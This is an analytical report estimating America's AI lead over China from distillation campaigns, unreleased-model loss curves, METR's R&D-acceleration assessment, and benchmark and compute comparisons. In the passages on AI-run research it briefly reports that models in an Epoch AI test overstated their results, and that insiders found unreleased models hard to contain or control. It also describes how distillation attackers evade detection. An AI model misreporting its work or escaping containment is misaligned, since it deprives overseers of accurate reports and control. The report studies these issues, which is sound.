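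Stealing a model's parameters, or weights, would be much faster. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy the 1.3 terabytes of a model like DeepSeek's V3 in three hours. The thief would have the model's full abilities that day and could run it on a few servers. The thief would not have the training data or code, so it might not know how to build a successor. But it could train its own models on the stolen model's outputs without an account that the owner could close. The thief could also steal a model that the owner had never released.

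Distillation is slower than theft but much easier, because the developer sells access to the outputs that the follower trains on. It can also take far less compute than training the original model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. American laboratories object when competitors distil their models through false accounts and in breach of their terms.

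### Distillation in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. By June, the total had passed 44 million, most of it attributed to Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* from SCSP, an American think tank. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and described one Alibaba operation with 151 million exchanges (ClawBeat, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, 2026). These counts are Anthropic's own, and the increase may partly reflect better detection.

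Three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), made a stronger claim in a joint advisory that month. They accuse six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. They also write that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

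The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. These dates are hard to reconcile, because the two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and long after R1's release. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but they cannot explain how R1 caught up with o1.

Interconnects' newsletter article *Kimi K3* takes the opposite view of Moonshot's model, which it ranks among the world's best. It argues that Moonshot succeeded mainly by scaling up known methods well, and that distillation contributed relatively little, if anything. The benchmark scores cannot settle this because, as SCSP acknowledges, they do not separate Chinese engineering from gains due to distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) also notes that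 the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, they would total about 300 billion tokens, roughly a fifth of what Chinchilla was trained on in 2022. That is too little to replace pretraining, but a great deal for teaching an existing model to reason, write code or use tools, the skills the campaigns reportedly targeted. A follower therefore needs a strong model of its own before distillation helps much. The agencies' word "core" seems too strong for development as a whole, though it may be right for the later stages of training.

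American companies can block some of this distillation. The agencies advise them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. But Chinese companies spread their requests over many providers and use resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where the requests come from. ClawBeat also describes laboratories buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks fairly simple to stop but these purchases much harder, since the original user may be an ordinary customer. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to restrain its AI models.

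### Steady leaks and sudden results

Ideas leak all the time, but outsiders see the effect only when the follower releases a model. SCSP gives approximate gaps between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch AI's index:

| Date | American lead, in points |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | 26 |
| January 2025 | 3 |
| November 2025 | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5 against Kimi K3, 2026 | 5 |

The lead shrank, grew and shrank again, and SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* finds a similar cycle between closed models and those anyone can download. One laboratory makes an advance and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap. This pattern fits the history of reasoning models better than steady catch-up does.

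Estimates of the lead can therefore go out of date quickly. Amodei said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best American ones on key benchmarks. Amodei may still have been right, because general benchmarks do not measure the ability to attack networks. But Moonshot must have been training the new model for part of the time that outsiders were judging the company by its previous one.

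Distillation can start almost as soon as a model is released. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. A follower that relies on distillation gains little while the leader holds back its best model, then has much more to learn from after the release. Its progress would come in steps even if its own research were steady, and each step would tend to bring it closer to the leader but not past it. To overtake the leader, it would need to develop a method the leader lacked, or to have a stolen model and enough compute to improve it faster than its owner could.

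## Unreleased models and AI-run research inside the laboratories

Until late 2026, outsiders judged American laboratories mainly by the models they sold, and could only guess what else they had. Then the two leading laboratories published figures for unreleased models. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which charted the company's pretraining progress from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. He admitted that publishing the chart gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought it more urgent that developers agree on shared safety measures, including limits based on such figures. On 4 December, Kaplan replied with a similar chart for Anthropic that included three unreleased models.

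### What the curves measure

Both charts show pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes the probability p it assigns to "chocolate". The loss on that word is −ln p, and the model's overall loss is the average over all the tokens in the test.

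A model's loss on a token is 0.69 if it gives the right token a 50% chance, and 1.39 if it gives it a 25% chance. The same relation converts an average loss into a typical probability. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, so they typically gave the right token a 37% and 40% chance, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's best public model, has a loss of 0.761 (47%), and the unreleased model has a loss of 0.732 (48%).

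These differences matter more than they appear to, because most tokens are easy to predict. Even a weak model can predict a closing bracket in a computer program. The remaining errors are mostly on tokens that require some understanding of what the program does.

### OpenAI's unreleased model

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), published by METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss curve. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The unreleased model's loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, a gap equal to about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate or sixteen months at the earlier rate.

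Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. If loss kept falling at the recent rate from the unreleased model's level, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months. But that rate is based on less than a year of data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who worries that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI concedes its test sample is small.

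Even if the bend is real, it doesn't mean that the models are improving seven times as fast. Loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the losses of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
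| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.732 | Not published |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points more than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but is much less capable. A rival watching only the loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models, probably the largest recent jump in method. The rival would also get no warning if further training turned today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider plausible in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*.

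### Anthropic's three internal models

Anthropic's chart is more informative about the gap between internal and public models, because Kaplan published capability scores as well as losses. The figures below are those that 机器之心 took from his charts. Each row compares an internal model with the best Claude model on sale by that month:

| 2026 | Public model | Public AECI | Internal AECI | Public loss | Internal loss |
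|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5.1 | 174.6 | 175.8 | 0.248 | 0.238 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 177.4 | 181.8 | 0.243 | 0.231 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 186.3 | 0.237 | 0.225 |

Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model in November, was weaker than a model the company already had internally in September. The capability gap between its internal and public models grew from 1.2 points to 6.9, while the gap in loss hardly changed. Anthropic's public models gained 9.5 points between June and November, so a gap of 6.9 points equals three to four months of progress at that pace. It is also slightly larger than the gain from o1 to o3.

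SCSP put the gap between Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 at about 5 points on Epoch AI's closely related index. Anthropic's unreleased progress is therefore about as large as the visible US lead over China. Beijing would badly underestimate how far behind China is if it looked only at the models Anthropic sells.

Kaplan says the internal model with the lowest loss is also the strongest Anthropic has deployed internally. His statement doesn't cover models still in training. The internal models may also cost too much to serve to millions of customers, which would partly explain the gap between them and the public models.

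### Why the two companies' figures cannot be compared

Anthropic's losses are around 0.23 and OpenAI's around 0.75, but this does not mean Anthropic's models are better. OpenAI tests its models on code from its own codebase, and some texts are much more predictable than others.

The companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 20 on a passage. If one model splits the passage into 25 tokens and the other into 20 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* removes this difference by dividing the total loss by the passage's length in bytes, but both companies would still need to use the same passage. OpenAI changed its token system between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this.

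The companies can be compared by how much each sped up on its own measure. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Between April and November, its public models improved at almost the same rate, about 0.022 a year. Including the November internal model raises the rate to about 0.043, roughly double. Part of that doubling may come from mixing release dates with the earlier dates at which internal models become available. Anthropic's chart therefore gives some support to the idea that pretraining sped up in 2026, but by far less than sevenfold, and most of the evidence comes from models that the public cannot use.

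AECI scores are a better basis for comparing the companies, but Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in the configuration sold to the public. Anthropic has no score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

### Less compute than outsiders had guessed

Raschka wished that OpenAI had plotted loss against training compute, since a curve over time cannot show whether a company found better methods or just used more chips. Anthropic partly answered that question for its own models by reporting that most of those it released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including reinforcement learning, and that many took considerably less. Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, he thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, though it would still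 need a great deal of compute for experiments and for producing training data.

Whether the statement covers Anthropic's largest models is in dispute. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. He thinks Mythos and Fable, the largest Claude models, may have used more, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. But the statement did lead him to accept that his earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series was probably too high.

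At 40% utilisation, a secret site with 100,000 H100s would need about 29 days for 10^26 operations and 87 days for 3 × 10^26. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, a state that had those methods could reproduce Fable 5 at such a site in about a month, though a model like Fable 5.2 would take longer. Another commenter concludes that covert projects are easier than the designers of one proposed international agreement assumed. That is right about the final training run, but a state that did not already have Anthropic's methods would need many more operations to discover them.

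### Models too dangerous to sell

A company may also hold back a model it does not trust. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Axios said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that the unreleased models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

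OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Employees call the internal models "far more powerful", but the published figures suggest a smaller difference. Ten weeks of progress at OpenAI and three or four months at Anthropic are substantial gaps, but they do not put the internal models in a different class. The employees may have been thinking of particular abilities, such as breaking into networks, where the gap is larger than a general index shows. They may also have known of models that neither chart includes.

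If the companies did stop releasing their best models, the gap would grow every month, and foreign governments would know less and less about its size. Larsen and colleagues describe delayed release as an overhang of capability. The company can end the overhang at any time by releasing the model, and someone could end it sooner by stealing the model.

### How much AI already speeds up research

A few months' gap could become much larger if laboratories used internal models to build their successors. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March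 2024 to October 2025.

METR's estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

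METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, that means it would be working at about 1.2 times its former pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the assessors were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. But training runs are only one use of compute, and Tadepalli argues that Anthropic's total research compute explains much of its acceleration. If so, AI would account for less of it.

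Outsiders cannot fully check METR's judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate quoted by Mowshowitz, suspected that the redacted evidence included loss figures. Anthropic published its loss curve a month later.

Anthropic's public statements had lagged behind what it knew. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version of the same document Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true factor was higher, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review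 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A foreign intelligence service that relied on the public version would have been somewhat less concerned than it should have been.

### What a doubled pace would do to a lead

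Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower, both progress at the same speed, and the leader then doubles its pace. Over the next six months, the leader makes twelve months' progress at the old speed and the follower makes six. If the leader then stopped, the follower would need twelve months to catch up, compared with six at the start. If the leader had instead sped up to 1.3 times the old pace, the follower would need just under eight months, and at three times the old pace it would need eighteen.

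The calendar lag would not have changed. The follower would have reached the level the leader had reached six months earlier, so an analyst who dated each side's models would still report a six-month lead. AI-run research could therefore open a gap within months that the most common measure of a lead would not show. In practice the gap would grow more slowly, because the follower would learn from the leader's releases and use its own AI systems to help with research.

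### Models that could not match a human method

Speeding up human researchers is much easier than replacing them. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

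This is only one task, but it is close to what a secret leap would require, since a follower needs methods the leader lacks to overtake it. The false reports are another obstacle, because a laboratory running thousands of AI researchers would need people to find out which of their discoveries were real. However, Epoch AI's result describes models available in mid-2026, and the laboratories' best models may do considerably better. Anthropic's November internal model, for example, scores 16 points above Fable 5 on AECI.

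The result is consistent with METR's, because programmers who delegate most of their coding to AI can run more experiments in a week even if the AI never produces a good idea.

### Whether experiments set the limit

Adding researchers, human or artificial, does not help much if they are all waiting for chips. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gave estimates of this effect in spring 2026. Anthropic's researchers said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research thought 1.6 times was more realistic. Because research also needs compute, Todd estimated that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress.

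Todd's figures imply an exponent of about 0.39 for labour in the kind of formula Tadepalli uses, because 1.6^0.39 ≈ 1.2. With compute fixed, a laboratory would then need six times as much research labour to double its pace, or 3.5 times as much with Tadepalli's own exponent of 0.55. With either exponent, each further doubling is harder to get from labour alone, and the real limit could be stricter than the formula suggests if some experiments cannot be shortened.

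Todd concluded that AI's help was too small to explain Mythos, which on Anthropic's index looked like six months of progress in two months. He thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely, and recommended watching the next few releases. METR's assessment about half a year later suggests the faster pace was more than a fluke.

The reply to the compute argument is that AI can also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If a better method halves the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many tests. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz says compute efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration, and frontier training runs below 10^26 operations are consistent with that. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic is also buying more chips, so its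 compute is not fixed.

This answer to the argument is stronger for a company like Anthropic than for a secret project, because some improvements show their value only in large tests, and a laboratory with a few hidden clusters can run few of those. AI-run research therefore looks more likely to extend an existing American lead without outsiders noticing than to let China overtake. A Chinese laboratory would need both unusually good AI researchers and enough chips to test their ideas.

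### What is known of unreleased Chinese models

The public knows almost nothing about Chinese laboratories' unreleased models. No Chinese company is known to have published a loss curve like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, or to have let an outside evaluator study its research for eleven weeks.

Outsiders can test the models that these companies publish for download. Magic measured several models' loss per byte on mathematical reasoning, where lower is better. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.678 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scored 0.695, compared with 0.619 for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Outsiders can use such tests to judge how well a company trains its models, but only after it releases one.

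In the scores accompanying Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, at least eight of the ten highest-scoring Chinese models at the end of 2025 were available for anyone to download, though the top one, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was not. Chinese companies that compete through open releases have a commercial reason to publish good models quickly, and they have fewer spare chips to run a stronger one internally. Both factors suggest that the gap between their released and unreleased models is smaller than Anthropic's.

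Neither consideration applies to a model built for the Chinese state, because it would not need to attract customers. Both also allow for a delay of a few months at an ordinary company, since a laboratory needs time to test and improve a model after pretraining. By SCSP's estimate of the public gap, if a Chinese company held back a model as far ahead of its public one as Anthropic's unreleased model was in November, that model would match or slightly exceed Fable 5. It would still be well behind what Anthropic had by then.

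## How wide the error is on an estimated lead

In 2026, estimates of the American lead over China ranged from about six weeks to eight months. Measurement error explains some of that spread, but the analysts also measured different things. Some reported the lead in months and others in percentages, and only some used private test questions that companies couldn't practise on. Nearly all compared only released models, which leaves out the stronger internal models that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed at the end of the year.

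### Counting back to the same score

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's capabilities index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. To measure it for each day, Epoch AI takes the score of the best Chinese model so far and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better. It treats scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

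To put models on one scale, Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on each benchmark follows an S-shaped curve. In its simplest form,

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Analysts can then compare models tested on different benchmarks, but they have to reduce everything a model can do to one number.

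The frontier advances in jumps, so a small change in a score can move the lag by months. In Epoch AI's data from December 2025, the best Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, scored 145.3 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8, a gap too large to count as a tie under the one-point rule. The lag on 1 December was therefore about seven and a half months, counted from the day before o3's release in April. In scores that Epoch AI published in 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December, had risen from 144.6 to 146.5, and o3 had risen to 147.3. Those two models tie, so the lag on the same day would be a little under four months, counted from the release of GPT-5 in August. A revision of about two points would thus have roughly halved the lead, and the interval around DeepSeek-V3.2's original score was six points wide.

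A later comparison by Epoch AI, covering January to May 2026, measures the gap between the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best closed ones. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this gap is close to the gap between the two countries. It averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 11. In time, the gap was four months if an open model counts as having caught up when the older closed model is not significantly better, and six months if the open model must score higher. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Mozilla also reported a four-month gap.

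### Tests that companies can practise on

The American government tests AI models at its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the frontier. By DeepSeek's own results, the model was only about two months behind. DeepSeek chose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed itself to a set of tests before it saw any scores. Five of its nine tests show where the two accounts part:

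| Test | Who can see the questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Anyone | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | Anyone | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Anyone | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | A few outside parties | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (software) | CAISI | 78% | 60% | 44% |

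DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on the public software test and 16 points behind on the private one, as one would expect if DeepSeek had tuned its model to well-known tests. But the privacy of a test can't fully explain the model's weak results, because it also did badly on the public hacking test. DeepSeek had not reported a result on that test and may have put less effort into hacking.

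CAISI combines the results on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, each plus or minus 28. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Z.ai placed its model between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding. CAISI found it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and level in hacking with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Scores on the mathematics tests also depended on the prompt. CAISI used a special one from Z.ai, and without it GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower, which is more than the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on those tests.

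The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing, whereas an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it staying about the same. PortBench is also private, so outsiders can't check it. But the abstract reasoning test comes from an independent foundation and shows as large a gap as PortBench does, and CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA. The eight-month figure is therefore reasonable for the mix of skills CAISI tested. CAISI's claim that the lead is growing is weaker, because it depends on the results of a few earlier Chinese models.

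### Why a gap of 3% can be a long lead

Stanford University's AI Index reported that the best American model was 2.7% ahead in March 2026 and that the gap had "effectively closed". The research firm Bloomberg Intelligence estimated the gap at 15% early in the year, 9% in May, 6% in June (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), and about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives the Stanford figure and the other Bloomberg estimates.

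A percentage can fall even if the lead in months doesn't change, because test scores can't exceed 100%. Suppose that the leader is always one unit of capability ahead on Ho and colleagues' curve, with s = 1, and that both sides improve at the same speed:

| Stage | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap as a share of the leader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 73% | 50% | 32% |
| Later | 95% | 88% | 7.5% |
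| Near the top | 98% | 95% | 3% |

A lead can appear to shrink because a test has become too easy to distinguish the leader from the follower, even though the follower is no closer than it was at the start. The choice of tests can also make the lead look smaller on a single day. DeepSeek V4's average is 2% below GPT-5.5's on CAISI's three mathematics tests, but 17% below across all nine tests.

The fall in Bloomberg's series could still be real. Chinese models did improve quickly in 2026, and a ranking that regularly replaces its questions is less affected by this problem. But a reader can't convert 3% into months without knowing how hard the tests were. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, whom China Daily also quotes, put the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough.

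### How far behind Kimi K3 was

Before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, American leaders took comfort in estimates that the US was six to twelve months ahead, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 beat the best American models in a public ranking of web-page design. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

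A blogger known as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, measured the lag on two different indexes. For each, the blogger counted back to the American models that scored just above and just below Kimi K3, and also compared smooth trend lines for the two countries:

| Index | Nearest American models | Trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
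| Epoch AI | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Tests of agentic tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Chinese companies have concentrated on those skills. Epoch AI's index takes account of how difficult each test is. The two indexes also lead to opposite forecasts. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but would never catch up on Epoch AI's.

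Even on Epoch AI's index, the lag is uncertain. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Measured against Epoch AI's scores from May, the low end of that interval gives a lag of about seven months and the high end just under three. Converting points into months also depends on which company's rate of progress one uses. By scaling01's estimates, Anthropic's scores were rising by 25 points a year and OpenAI's by 14.3. An 8-point gap therefore equals about four months of Anthropic's progress, or nearly seven of OpenAI's.

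Kimi K3 did worst at hacking. Earlier in July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), had reported that the best open models performed like closed ones four to seven months older, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. UK AISI warned that the smaller gap did not show whether open models would match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The later *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so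 on about 20.

Kimi K3's position on the agencies' trend chart is based only on that one set of 41 tasks, so its interval is wider than those of other models. The agencies gave no figure in months. Chris McGuire, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), interpreted their results as a lag of about six months in hacking and estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall.

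All these figures are backward-looking. scaling01 also estimated that China would need 11 months (90% interval about 9 to 14) to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April. This forecast and the backward-looking figures can both be right, because Kimi K3's score doesn't measure how far the leader has moved since. Anthropic's staff had been using a version of Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement, so counting from when they started using it would make the lag longer.

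scaling01 suspected that Kimi K3 only seemed to have caught up because American companies were holding back better models. The charts that OpenAI and Anthropic published later support this. If Anthropic's internal models were three to four months ahead of its products, and Moonshot was holding back nothing, a public lead of five months would mean a real one of eight or nine.

### The estimates from November

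By late November, the news suggested that the gap might widen again. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, wrote that Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind. This is a forecast, so it doesn't contradict lower measurements from the summer.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that an American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power in foreign data centres. If Moonshot loses that access completely, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November, but better American defences against distillation helped delay it, and the new rule could push it into 2027.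 The accounts of both companies' plans come from unnamed people familiar with them, who might have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage.

Z.ai also released a smaller model that month, GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion. If that is true, Z.ai was falling behind schedule for lack of data and chips while finding a way to need fewer of them.

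In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) instead want to know what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese laboratories can do with their own chips, staff and data from what they get from the United States through smuggling, distillation and other routes. Test scores can't be used to separate these, since they measure only the finished model. Starting from the chips and methods lets researchers ask how much each contributes.

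### From effective compute to months

Effective compute, the product of physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, gives another way to estimate a lead. Suppose that the leader has effective compute E1, the follower has E2, and the leader's grows by a factor of g each year. The leader had as much as the follower has now t years ago, where

E2 × g^t = E1

Solving for t and multiplying by 12 gives the lead in months:

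lead = 12 × ln(E1/E2) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fourfold a year and methods improve sixfold, g is 24. A 20-fold advantage is then worth 12 × 3.00 / 3.18, or about 11 months. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Assumed yearly growth | g | Lead from a 20-fold advantage | Lead from a 2.5-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute constant, methods 6× | 6 | 20 months | 6.1 months |
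| Compute 4×, methods 3× | 12 | 14.5 months | 4.4 months |
| Compute 4×, methods 6× | 24 | 11.3 months | 3.5 months |
| Compute 4×, methods 10× | 40 | 9.7 months | 3.0 months |

When progress is faster, the same advantage amounts to a shorter lead in time, because the leader was at the follower's current level more recently. The first row matters because, judging by Anthropic's 2026 models, training runs for the best models may no longer be growing fourfold a year.

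Advantages of 20-fold and 2.5-fold are both realistic. The first is close to the low end of the Institute for Progress's range for chips made in 2026 without exports or smuggling, and the second is within its range for unrestricted H200 exports. At g = 24, going from the first to the second would shorten the lead by almost eight months.

### Hidden chips and hidden methods

The same formula gives the effect of an error in the count of Chinese chips. Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate of 660,000 H100e is in addition to the 1.2 million counted for China at the end of 2025, so an analyst who left it out would have to multiply China's compute by 1.86 / 1.2 = 1.55. This would change the estimated lead by 12 × ln(1.55) / ln(24), or 1.7 months.

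| What the analyst missed | Factor | Months off the lead, g = 24 | Months off the lead, g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 smuggled H100e (low end) | 1.24 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 660,000 smuggled H100e (median) | 1.55 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 1.6 million smuggled H100e (high end) | 2.33 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| A method twice as efficient | 2 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| A method six times as efficient | 6 | 6.8 | 8.7 |

At g = 24, even the high end of the smuggling estimate would shorten the lead by only about three months. A secret sixfold algorithmic gain would shorten it by nearly seven months, as much as the average lead on Epoch AI's index. To get the same effect from hardware, China would need to have hidden 6 million H100e, about nine times the median estimate.

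If an American government worried about a sudden leap considers only the size of the possible error, it should therefore worry more about methods than about smuggled chips. But China almost certainly has some smuggled chips, whereas a sixfold gain from better methods is less likely, because one laboratory would have to make about a year's worth of ordinary progress and keep it secret. A twofold gain is more plausible, but it would matter less than the high end of the smuggling estimate.

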